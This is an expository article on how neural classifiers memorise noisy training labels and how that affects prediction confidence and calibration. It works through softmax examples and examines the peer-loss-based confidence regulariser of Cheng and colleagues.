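# Prediction confidence and robustness to label noise

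## Label noise, memorisation and confidence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or film reviews, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Some of the labels are wrong, and these errors are called label noise. Crowdworkers misread pictures, and web scrapers label an image with whatever text is next to it. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. A network that trains long enough on noisy labels tends to learn the wrong ones too, and it then usually does worse on new inputs.

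Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, proposed training a network towards confident predictions, which should discourage it from learning wrong labels. Their reasoning is roughly that learning wrong labels makes predictions less confident. Judging this idea requires some understanding of how a network computes its probabilities and how a label, right or wrong, affects them.

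### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each input, a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. For example, if a network with three classes produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

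| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Cross-entropy if this is the given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The network predicts "cat", the class with the highest probability. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the training label. The loss is small if that label is "cat" and about six times as large if someone has mislabelled the picture "horse".

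Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) centres its analysis on the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits, which is the prediction minus the label, where the label is a vector with 1 for the given class and 0 elsewhere. A label that contradicts the network's current prediction therefore produces a larger gradient than one that agrees with it. With the label "cat", the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Training moves against the gradient, so the cat logit rises and the other two fall. With the wrong label "horse", the gradient is (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), so the cat logit falls and the horse logit rises. The gradient on the horse logit is almost three times as large as the one the correct label produced on the cat logit.

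### Kinds of label noise

An example's clean label is its true class, and its given label is the one in the training set. The noise rate is the share of examples where the two differ. A transition matrix describes how the errors are distributed across classes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an example of true class *i* has the given label *j*, so each row adds up to one.

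| True class | Symmetric noise (cat, dog, horse) | Asymmetric noise (cat, dog, horse) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| dog | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.70, 0 |
| horse | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 |

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. Asymmetric noise depends on the true class. In the table, for example, annotators confuse cats with dogs but always label horses correctly. A common version in experiments is pair-flip noise, in which every mislabelled example gets the label of the next class on the list.

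Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual example, so one matrix is not enough to describe the noise. A photograph of a cat in daylight might have the row (0.98, 0.02, 0), and one of a cat at dusk (0.55, 0.45, 0). Human labelling errors tend to be instance-dependent because people make more mistakes on hard examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Cheng and colleagues found that models overfitted more readily to instance-dependent noise than to symmetric noise at the same 40% rate.

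A published noise rate can overstate the share of wrong labels. Some experimenters pick 40% of the examples in a ten-class dataset and redraw their labels at random from all ten classes, including the true one, so only 36% of the labels are wrong. The type of noise also matters. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, 40% of the cats are still labelled "cat" and each wrong class gets under 7%. With 60% pair-flip noise, most cats carry the same wrong label, and nothing in the data shows that it is wrong.

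### Memorisation and the order of learning

In work on label noise, memorisation means fitting a training example's given label when that label is wrong. Large networks can memorise many such labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. An Inception network, a standard image classifier of the time, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than chance, compared with 85.75% when trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy was 95.2%.

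The finding still holds ten years later, and theorists are still working out what it implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, takes it to mean that explanations of generalisation based only on a network's architecture are usually too weak. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a model can fit its training data perfectly and also predict well on new data.

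Networks trained on noisy labels can learn to predict the true classes before they memorise the wrong labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, put random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted their training sets, and then fell. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual examples. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, their network at first predicted the true class even for many mislabelled images, and only later switched to the wrong labels.

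Networks fit the clean examples first because the correct labels dominate the gradient early in training. All predictions are about equally poor at that stage, so prediction minus label has a similar size for every example, and the majority of labels determines the direction of the sum over the training set. Once the network has fitted the clean examples, their gradients shrink towards zero, while the mislabelled examples keep large gradients and dominate the sum. Liu and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, when the number of features is nearly as large as the number of examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to a two-layer convolutional network. In its model, the network first classifies every training example by its true class, even the mislabelled ones, and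 then overfits a fixed share of those. The proof requires flip rates below one half and a particular balance between signal and background in the images. The paper shows the damage to test accuracy on a test set that reuses background patches from the training images, so memorisation might do less harm elsewhere.

The clearest recent measurements come from a small experiment. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST under symmetric noise for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with ten runs at each noise rate. The memorised share is the fraction of mislabelled training images for which the network predicts the wrong label given in the training data.

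| Noise rate | Mislabelled images predicted as their true class, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Final memorised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation set in around epoch 10 to 12. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, had stated that this order holds provided that clean labels form the majority within each labelled class. The bottom rows of the table suggest that, at least for symmetric noise, it is enough for the clean label to be the most frequent one.

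Language models can behave in the same way. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of them with a wrong answer. One training item, for example, gave 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473. After 4,000 steps, the model gave the correct sum (here 5485) for nearly all the mislabelled items, although it had never seen the correct sums for them. After about 5,000 steps, it began to switch to the wrong answers from its training data. By the end, it had memorised almost all of the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

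Memorising wrong labels does more harm at higher noise rates. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels in a two-class sentiment task lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B from 94.4% to 57.7% and that of Llama-2 7B from 94.1% to 85.1%. Typing errors in 40% of the inputs barely changed either model's accuracy. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards.

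Networks don't always learn clean labels first. Du and colleagues themselves point to grokking, where a network memorises its training set and finds the general rule only much later. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113, using the whole training set for every update, and found that the networks fitted wrong labels faster than clean ones early in training. They argue that a small group of mislabelled examples gets a larger push per example when all of them act together in each update, and that small random batches disrupt this effect. They repeated the test on MNIST with 5% noise. The network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the clean ones after one epoch, and 6.5% and 46.3% after two. Since guessing among ten digits gives 10%, the MNIST result is weak evidence for a general effect, though the arithmetic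 result is more reliable.

Memorisation does not erase what the network learned before it. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the activations of inner layers, using only the corrupted training data. As the networks memorised, their test accuracy dropped, but the accuracy of probes on the best layers usually dropped less and levelled off higher. Bai and colleagues had already found that later layers are much more sensitive to wrong labels than earlier ones.

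### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives its top class, which is 0.665 in the cat example. Two other measures are common. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, here 0.42. Entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. It measures how spread out the whole prediction is, so low entropy means high confidence. In the example it is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities.

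The measures can disagree about which prediction is more confident. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but the second is more confident by margin and the first by entropy.

Definitions of confidence also vary. Cheng and colleagues call a prediction confident only if every probability in it is 0 or 1. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, work mostly with two classes and subtract the probability of the other class from that of the target class. Their measure is negative when the model is wrong, so it mixes confidence with correctness. Researchers also have to measure confidence per example before averaging, because a confident "cat" prediction and a confident "dog" prediction average to an even split. In the main MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, the entropy of the average prediction stayed above 99% of its maximum throughout,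 however confident the predictions for individual images were.

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the top class is the true one, and it does not depend on how high the top probability is. Doubling the logits in the example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.867 without changing the prediction. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 on a thousand images is well calibrated if it is right on about 900 of them, and overconfident if it is right on 600. A method can therefore raise confidence without improving accuracy, which can worsen calibration.

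### The claim in three steps

Cheng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, explain in a short passage why confident predictions should matter. When a model fits label noise, they write, "its predictions often become less confident", because the noise corrupts the signal in the clean data. From this they conclude that "encouraging confident predictions plays against fitting to label noise". They present this as an intuition, in support of an extra loss term they call the confidence regulariser, and they add the condition that the correct label be likelier than any particular wrong one. The argument contains three claims:

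1. Fitting label noise lowers a model's confidence.
2. Pushing confidence up hinders the fitting of label noise.
3. Hindering the fitting of label noise improves accuracy on clean labels.

Researchers can test whether fitting noise lowers confidence by observation alone. They train a network on noisy labels and check whether its confidence falls as it memorises a larger share of the mislabelled examples. They have to specify the measure of confidence and the inputs, because confidence may change differently on mislabelled training examples, clean training examples and test images.

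Testing whether raising confidence hinders memorisation requires training the same network with and without a term that rewards confidence. Low confidence might accompany memorisation without causing it, in which case raising confidence would have no effect on memorisation. The memorised share also needs to be compared with the share expected if the network had memorised nothing. Under 40% pair-flip noise, Baygorrea and Gomes measured a memorised share of 21% after one epoch, where 19% would be expected without any memorisation.

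Reducing memorisation can fail to improve accuracy even where the other two claims hold. A training method that keeps a network from fitting rare wrong labels may also keep it from fitting rare but correct examples. Sometimes memorisation has also done little harm to accuracy in the first place. The addition models of Du and colleagues, for example, memorised their wrong sums and still added correctly.

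## When fitting noisy labels lowers confidence and when it raises it

Fitting noisy labels lowers a network's confidence if the network learns how often the labels of similar images are wrong, because it then spreads its probability over several classes. If it instead learns the wrong label of each particular image, it becomes confident in that label.

### Learning how often labels are wrong

Suppose a training set contains many cat pictures that a network cannot tell apart, so it has to give them all the same prediction. Annotators labelled 70% of them "cat" and 30% "dog". If the network gives "cat" the probability *p*, its average cross-entropy on these pictures is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this loss, −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. At *p* = 0.99 the loss is 1.39, because every picture labelled "dog" has a loss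 of 4.6. A network that would have been perfectly confident with clean labels therefore learns to predict "cat" with probability 0.7.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. The noisy posterior *q*ₖ is the probability that an input is labeled *k*, noise included, and *p*ₖ is the network's predicted probability for that class. The average cross-entropy, −Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, equals the entropy of *q*, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ/*p*ₖ). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is the noisy posterior itself. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a clear picture of a cat should get 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4/9, or about 0.044, for each other class. "Cat" still ranks first, so accuracy on clean labels does not suffer.

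Wei and colleagues derive the effect in another form. With two classes and symmetric noise at rate *e*, the average loss on noisy labels equals the loss on the clean label plus *e* times ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the true class. The extra term grows with *p*, so the noise penalizes confidence in the true class, more heavily at higher noise rates.

How much confidence drops depends on the type of noise and on the measure of confidence. Under 40% pair-flip noise, the best prediction gives 0.6 to the true class and 0.4 to the next class on the list. The top probability is the same as under 40% symmetric noise, but the entropy is 0.67 instead of 1.55 and the margin is 0.2 instead of 0.56. The pair-flip prediction is therefore more confident by entropy but less confident by margin. At 90% pair-flip noise, the best prediction gives 0.9 to the wrong class, so confidence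 increases with the noise rate once the rate passes one half.

Noise at low rates can even raise confidence. For example, suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If annotators call 40% of dogs "cat" and never call a cat "dog", the noisy posterior for "cat" is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, up from 0.5 with clean labels. Noise is guaranteed to lower confidence only when it spreads labels out, as symmetric noise does.

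### Learning the label of each image

The photographs in a real training set are nearly all different, and each has one label. A large network can tell them apart, so it can lower its loss on each image separately by giving the image's label a probability near 1, whether that label is right or wrong. Once every given label is the top class, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than one lowers the loss further. Confidence on the training set therefore keeps rising as long as training continues, unless something else in the training procedure limits it.

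The table compares two idealised networks at the end of training, with ten classes, clear images and 40% symmetric noise.

| | Learns only the noise rate | Fits every example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on clean training images | 0.6 | near 1 |
| Confidence on mislabelled training images | 0.6 | near 1 |
| Top class on mislabelled training images | true class | wrong given label |
| Training images with the true class on top | 100% | 60% |
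| Average training loss | 1.55 | near 0 |

A network that learns only the noise rate has memorised nothing, because it still predicts the true class of every mislabelled image. Its confidence is low because it has fitted the overall noise rate. If its average training loss falls clearly below 1.55, the network is exploiting differences between individual images and has started to memorise.

Many training sets lie between these extremes because they contain groups of near-duplicates. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) defines memorisation in a way that covers the whole range. A model memorises the labels of a repeated input if the probability it gives each class equals that class's share of the input's labels. For example, it predicts "cat" with probability 2/3 for an input with three copies, two of them labelled "cat", and it predicts the label of an input that occurs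 only once with probability 1.

Under 30% noise with two classes, this rule gives an average top probability of 1 for inputs with one copy, 0.79 for those with three and 0.75 for those with five. This average approaches 0.7 as the number of copies grows. Fitting noisy labels therefore lowers confidence more on common kinds of image than on rare ones. Liu's definition also includes randomness between training runs, so a set of networks can satisfy it even if each is certain and they disagree with one another.

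A network that ends up confident in a wrong label first becomes less confident. Suppose it has learned the noise rate and gives a cat mislabelled "horse" a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.044 for "horse". If the prediction then moved in a straight line towards a probability of 1 for "horse", its top probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.39 before rising to 1. A researcher would conclude that memorisation lowers confidence if they measured it halfway through, but raises it if they measured it at the end.

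### Predictions on new images

A network can be certain about its training images without being certain about new ones. A new cat picture resembles some training pictures labelled "cat" and others with wrong labels. If the network's output for the new picture depends on many of these training pictures, their effects partly cancel and the predicted probability is spread across labels. If the output depends mainly on one of them, the network may predict that picture's label with high confidence.

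Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, showed that label noise carries over to new images. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a WideResNet, a large image classifier, until it made no errors on these labels. It then classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, although the labels had not marked cats as a separate group, and classified other animals largely as before. The effect disappeared when they stopped training early, and it was absent in a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs well even with correct labels.

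The experiment recorded only the top class, so the confidence of the wrong predictions is unknown. Nakkiran and Bansal also report preliminary evidence about single images. They trained many networks, each on a fresh sample, and the share that gave a test image a particular label was close to the noisy posterior for that label. A vote among the networks mostly recovered the correct class. The noisy posterior can thus appear as disagreement between networks, even though each network may be quite certain.

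The MNIST results of Baygorrea and Gomes are consistent with this, since final test accuracy was close to the share of correct training labels at every noise rate. A network that had learned only the noise rate would have kept its high accuracy throughout. Fine-tuned language models don't always reproduce the noise this closely. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Qwen2-0.5B still scored 90.7% with 20% of its sentiment labels flipped and 81.6% with 30% flipped.

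### Confidence measured during training

The experiments cited most directly for the claim use points on a plane. Wei and colleagues generated two ring-shaped classes, one inside the other, flipped 40% of the labels in each and trained a classifier with cross-entropy. They plotted the difference between the two class probabilities, marking values below 0.4 as low confidence, and found that the noise generally made predictions less confident. This is consistent with the noisy posterior, which gives the two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that learned this posterior would have a difference of 0.2 everywhere, so all its predictions would count as low confidence.

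Liu ran a similar test, training a two-layer network on a disc inside a ring with 20% random label noise. The network's predictions were concentrated when the labels were clean, and noise widened the uncertain region around the class boundary. Liu takes this as a sign that the network is memorising a mixture of labels.

Both results come from colour plots without summary statistics. They are also not independent confirmations, because Yang Liu co-wrote both papers and the one by Cheng and colleagues. The bigger problem is that the data are points on a plane, which lie close together, so a small network can't easily draw a separate region around each mislabelled one. The experiments therefore show what happens when a network learns the noise rate, and are weak evidence about a large image classifier that memorises thousands of individual photographs.

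Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to that case. It tracked the losses of clean and mislabelled examples during training, and the two groups' losses did not stay separate. We would expect this from a network that fits every label separately, even if its confidence is not low.

A ResNet18, a standard image classifier, was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with plain cross-entropy and symmetric label noise. Before it began to fit the wrong labels, its confidence was far below its accuracy on the clean training images, the mislabelled ones (scored against their true classes) and the test images. The gap was wider at 40% noise than at 20%, which suggests that the noise caused at least part of it. The gap was widest at around 21,000 training steps, just as the network began to fit the noise.

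After that, the groups of images diverged. By the end of training, both the ResNet18 and a smaller network, ShuffleNetV2, were overconfident on mislabelled training images and underconfident on clean ones. On test images, confidence was close to accuracy.

The measurements over time define confidence as one minus the ratio of the prediction's entropy to its maximum possible entropy, which gives lower values than the top probability. For the noisy posterior with 100 classes and 40% noise, the top probability is 0.6 and the entropy-based measure is 0.45. Part of the early gap between confidence and accuracy therefore comes from the choice of measure. The pattern at the end of training was the same with both measures.

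A network can be overconfident without being highly confident. If it gives every mislabelled image a probability of 0.5 for its wrong label, its accuracy on those images is zero and it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 results show that confidence on memorised images exceeded accuracy, but they don't show that the network was certain.

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100 and compared its top class for each training image with its top class for a cropped, flipped or partly covered version of that image. They defined consistency as the share of images for which the two classes agree. Networks trained on noisy labels were less consistent than networks trained on clean labels, and consistency fell more for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones.

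If a network has memorised the wrong label for a single image, a small change to the image can make it predict another class. Such inconsistency is separate from low confidence, because a network can predict "horse" with 99% confidence for the original and "cat" with 99% confidence for a cropped version. It can also give both versions the same low-confidence prediction.

Englesson and Azizpour also tested whether inconsistency plays a causal role by adding a loss term that rewards agreement between the predictions for two altered versions of an image. With 40% symmetric noise and one fixed setting of the loss, validation accuracy was 71.5% without the term, 72.9% with the term applied only to clean examples, and 74.1% with it applied only to mislabelled examples. Stabilising predictions on mislabelled examples therefore helps, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of making those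 predictions more confident.

### Calibration in recent experiments

Confidence fell substantially in a November 2026 experiment with a fine-tuned language model. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks an answer from a list. Another language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. They replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, trained Laya for four passes through the data and tested it on 1,065 new examples with unaltered labels. In the table, confusable-pair noise means that each wrong label is the answer that models trained on unaltered labels most often confuse with the right one.

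| Added label noise | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | +6.6 | 93.5% |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −4.6 | 82.1% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −12.3 | 71.2% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −24.3 | 53.8% |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.2 | 72.2% |

Adding 10% label noise hardly changed accuracy but made an overconfident model underconfident. The usual summary statistic, expected calibration error, doesn't show this switch because it groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, whatever its direction. It was 7.0 points with clean labels and 6.4 with the noise.

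The measured confidences are close to what we would expect from a model that fits the noisy posterior. Multiplying the clean model's mean confidence by the share of labels left intact gives about 85%, 75% and 57% for the three symmetric runs, within about four points of the measured values. Confidence was also nearly equal under the two kinds of 20% noise, as expected if the true class keeps a probability of about 0.8 in both.

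However, Laya's training ends with temperature scaling, which could produce much the same result without changing what the network has learned. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. A number above one lowers confidence without changing the top class. In the noisy runs, the held-out data included wrong labels too, so the model looked less accurate than it was. Khan and Misri point out that their design can't separate this effect from the effect of noise on the network. They also trained only one model for each noise setting.

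Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, calculated how large the error from noisy calibration labels can be. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other *k* − 1 classes, a network with true accuracy *A* appears to have an accuracy of (1 − ε)*A* + (1 − *A*)ε/(*k* − 1). With ten classes and 20% noise, a network that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 72.2%. If its confidence is also 90%, it looks overconfident by about 18 points, and temperature scaling lowers its confidence even though it already matched the true accuracy.

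Penso tested this on networks trained on clean labels. For a ResNet-50 that classified images of skin lesions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.5 points. Temperature scaling with clean labels reduced the gap to 2.0, but scaling with 20% of the labels wrong increased it to 18.8. Wrong labels can thus severely distort a network's confidence even when the network never trained on them.

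Laya's four passes through the data also left little time for memorisation. Khan and Misri trained for longer only on small sets without added noise. With 143 examples, going from 4 passes to 54 raised accuracy by 1.9 points but increased calibration error from 6.7 to 20.6. Repetition can therefore worsen calibration even without added noise. A long run on noisy labels, scored before temperature scaling, would better test how memorisation affects confidence.

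Ordinary fine-tuning can affect calibration too. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that open language models were significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. An experiment on label noise in language models therefore needs a comparison model fine-tuned on clean labels, like the one Khan and Misri used.

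*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reproduces a manuscript that concludes that label noise makes deep learning models overconfident, and that asymmetric noise does more harm. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that confidence rose, because a model also becomes more overconfident when its accuracy falls further than its confidence. If noise lowers accuracy from 95% to 60% and confidence from 97% to 80%, the gap between them grows from 2 to 20 percentage points even though confidence fell.

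### Where the claim holds

The claim is best supported early in training under symmetric noise. Networks then mostly predict the true classes, and the CIFAR-100 measurements show low confidence on both training and test images. The claim should also hold late in training if a network cannot separate individual examples, as with a small network on points in a plane or a training set full of near-duplicates.

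Fitting noisy labels raises a large network's confidence on mislabelled images that it has fully memorised. Confidence dips temporarily while the prediction switches to the wrong label, then rises as cross-entropy drives that label's probability towards 1. Confidence on clean training images should rise at the same time, although in the CIFAR-100 networks it still lagged behind accuracy at the end. On new images, confidence can fall or rise, depending on whether the network blends the labels of similar training images or copies one of them.

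Low confidence is therefore a poor indicator of memorisation. In the CIFAR-100 runs, confidence was furthest below accuracy when the network was just starting to memorise, before most of the damage had occurred.

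## How a confidence term weakens the pull of a wrong label

Rewarding confidence could still hinder the memorisation of wrong labels. For a single training example, the reward slows the learning of a wrong label if the network already predicts another class confidently and the reward has enough weight. If that prediction is wrong and the label is correct, the reward slows the learning of the correct label just as much.

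### Peer loss

Cheng and colleagues built their confidence regulariser on peer loss, an earlier loss function. Liu and Guo introduced it in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), taking the idea from peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that reward people for honest answers when nobody can check the truth. One of these rules counts how often two people agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one person's answer to a random question matches the other's answer to another random question. Liu and Guo treat the classifier's predictions as one person's answers and the noisy labels as the other's. If 90% of the labels are "cat", a classifier that always predicts "cat" matches 90% of them, but it also matches 90% of randomly drawn labels, so it scores zero.

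The peer loss of a training example is its cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of a randomly paired input and label:

ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹⱼ)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for input x, ỹ is a given label, and i and j are two training examples picked at random.

Subtracting the loss of the random pair can cancel the effect of label noise. Suppose two classes have label error rates e₁ and e₂, and a prediction has loss ℓ₁ under label 1 and ℓ₂ under label 2. Its expected loss on the noisy label is (1 − e₁ − e₂) times its loss on the true label, plus e₁ℓ₂ + e₂ℓ₁. The added terms are the same for both true classes, so they also appear in the expected loss of the random pair, and the subtraction removes them. With error rates of 20% and 30%, the expected peer loss on noisy data is half of that on clean data, and the same classifier minimises both.

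This only works if every image of a class has the same chance of a wrong label. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2020) shows that otherwise each group of images has its own factor. If annotators mislabel 10% of each class in daylight and 40% at dusk, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so the harder dusk photographs count for a quarter as much as the daylight ones. Liu adds that proofs of this kind assume that predictions don't depend on the annotators' errors, which is false for a network that has memorised those errors.

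With unbalanced classes, the classifier with the lowest peer loss isn't always the most accurate, even on clean labels. Liu and Guo therefore multiply the subtracted term by a weight α. For a loss that counts errors, their formula gives α = 1 when the classes are balanced, and α = 0 when they are unbalanced but mislabeled at equal rates.

### From random pairs to the confidence regulariser

Over many draws, every image meets every label in the training set equally often. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the random pair with its average. Each image gets its own correction, which is its mean cross-entropy over labels drawn from the training set. The expected loss over the whole set stays the same. They then give the correction a weight β, so the loss for an image with given label y is

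−ln pᵧ + β Σ πₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and πₖ is the share of training labels that are k. The second term is the confidence regulariser, and β = 1 gives averaged peer loss. The shares come from counting the noisy labels, so nobody has to estimate the noise rate.

The table applies this to the cat picture from the first section, with three equally common labels.

| Prediction (cat, dog, horse) | Average loss over random labels | Loss at β = 1, label "cat" | Loss at β = 1, label "horse" |
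|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.41 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 2.14 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

A confident prediction has a high average loss on random labels because most of them contradict it. Subtracting that average therefore favours confident predictions.

However, the term rewards confidence only if the labels are about equally common. Minimising average cross-entropy draws predictions towards the overall label frequencies, so subtracting it from the loss pushes them away. Liu expresses this by writing expected peer loss as the difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one involving the noisy labels of each input and the other the overall frequencies. With balanced classes, moving away from the overall frequencies means becoming more confident. But if 90% of the labels are "cat" and 10% "dog", the average cross-entropy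 is 0.33 for the prediction (0.9, 0.1) and 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting it favours the less confident prediction.

### Why moderate predictions are never optimal

The cross-entropy of a label is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, minus that label's logit. At β = 1, subtracting the average cross-entropy over the labels cancels the logarithm. If the labels are equally common, the loss is then the average logit minus the given label's logit. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1 − 2 = −1 under the label "cat" and 1 − 0 = 1 under "horse", as in the table. This loss is linear in the logits and has no minimum, because raising the given label's logit always lowers it.

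Cheng and colleagues extend the point to a network trained on a whole distribution of images and labels. Their Theorem 1 shows that a prediction giving every class a positive probability is never a local optimum of averaged peer loss. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so training keeps pushing at least one of them towards zero. The proof shows that raising the probabilities of labels that are more common for an image than they are overall, and lowering the others, always reduces the loss.

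The theorem assumes a network of unlimited capacity, updates by gradient descent, and outputs that vary smoothly with the weights. Unlimited capacity is the strongest assumption, because it lets the prediction change in a small neighbourhood of one image and stay the same everywhere else.

The theorem implies that the probability of at least one class approaches 0. With two classes, the other probability must then approach 1, but with three or more, confidence can stay well below 1. Suppose the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse" are equally common overall, and annotators label half the pictures of some kind "cat" and the other half "dog". For these pictures, the loss raises the cat and dog logits equally and lowers the horse logit, so the prediction approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0) and confidence is still only 0.5.

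Peer loss can also make a wrong prediction more confident, because if an image occurs only once and has a wrong label, it pushes the prediction towards that label. Liu proves for two classes that peer loss favours the true label with high probability for inputs that occur often, but has a substantial chance of favouring the wrong one for rare inputs. With balanced classes and 30% noise, peer loss favours the majority label among an input's copies. That label is wrong for 30% of inputs with one copy, 22% of those with three and 16% of those with five.

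This problem doesn't show up in plots of two-dimensional data. Liu and Guo trained classifiers on a disc surrounded by a ring, with 20% of the labels flipped, and the boundary was blurred with cross-entropy and sharp with peer loss. Neighbouring points in this data act almost like copies of one another, so the majority label among them is nearly always correct.

### How fast a wrong label closes the gap

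To see whether the regulariser hinders memorisation, we can calculate how fast a contradicting label changes a prediction. Let p be the probability of the network's top class and q the probability of the given label, a different class. The gap is the difference between their logits, and the label catches up with the top class when the gap reaches zero. We treat the logits as free parameters, so that each update moves them directly against the gradient, and assume that all labels are equally common.

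Since the gradient of cross-entropy is the prediction minus the label, an update changes the top logit by −p and the given label's logit by 1 − q, in units of the learning rate. The gap therefore closes at the rate 1 + (p − q). The regulariser changes the two logits by β(p − 1/K) and β(q − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, and so widens the gap by β(p − q). Together, the two terms close the gap at the rate

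1 − (β − 1)(p − q)

| Top class, p | Given label, q | Plain cross-entropy | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform, ten classes) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.04 |

Under plain cross-entropy, a contradicting label pulls harder on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one. *Confidence Falls Short* (Huang, Wu and Yang, 2026), a study of models that combine inputs such as sound and video, derives the same rate. At β = 1, the pull no longer depends on confidence. At β = 2, the label hardly moves a confident prediction, but a network with uniform predictions still learns from it at the usual speed.

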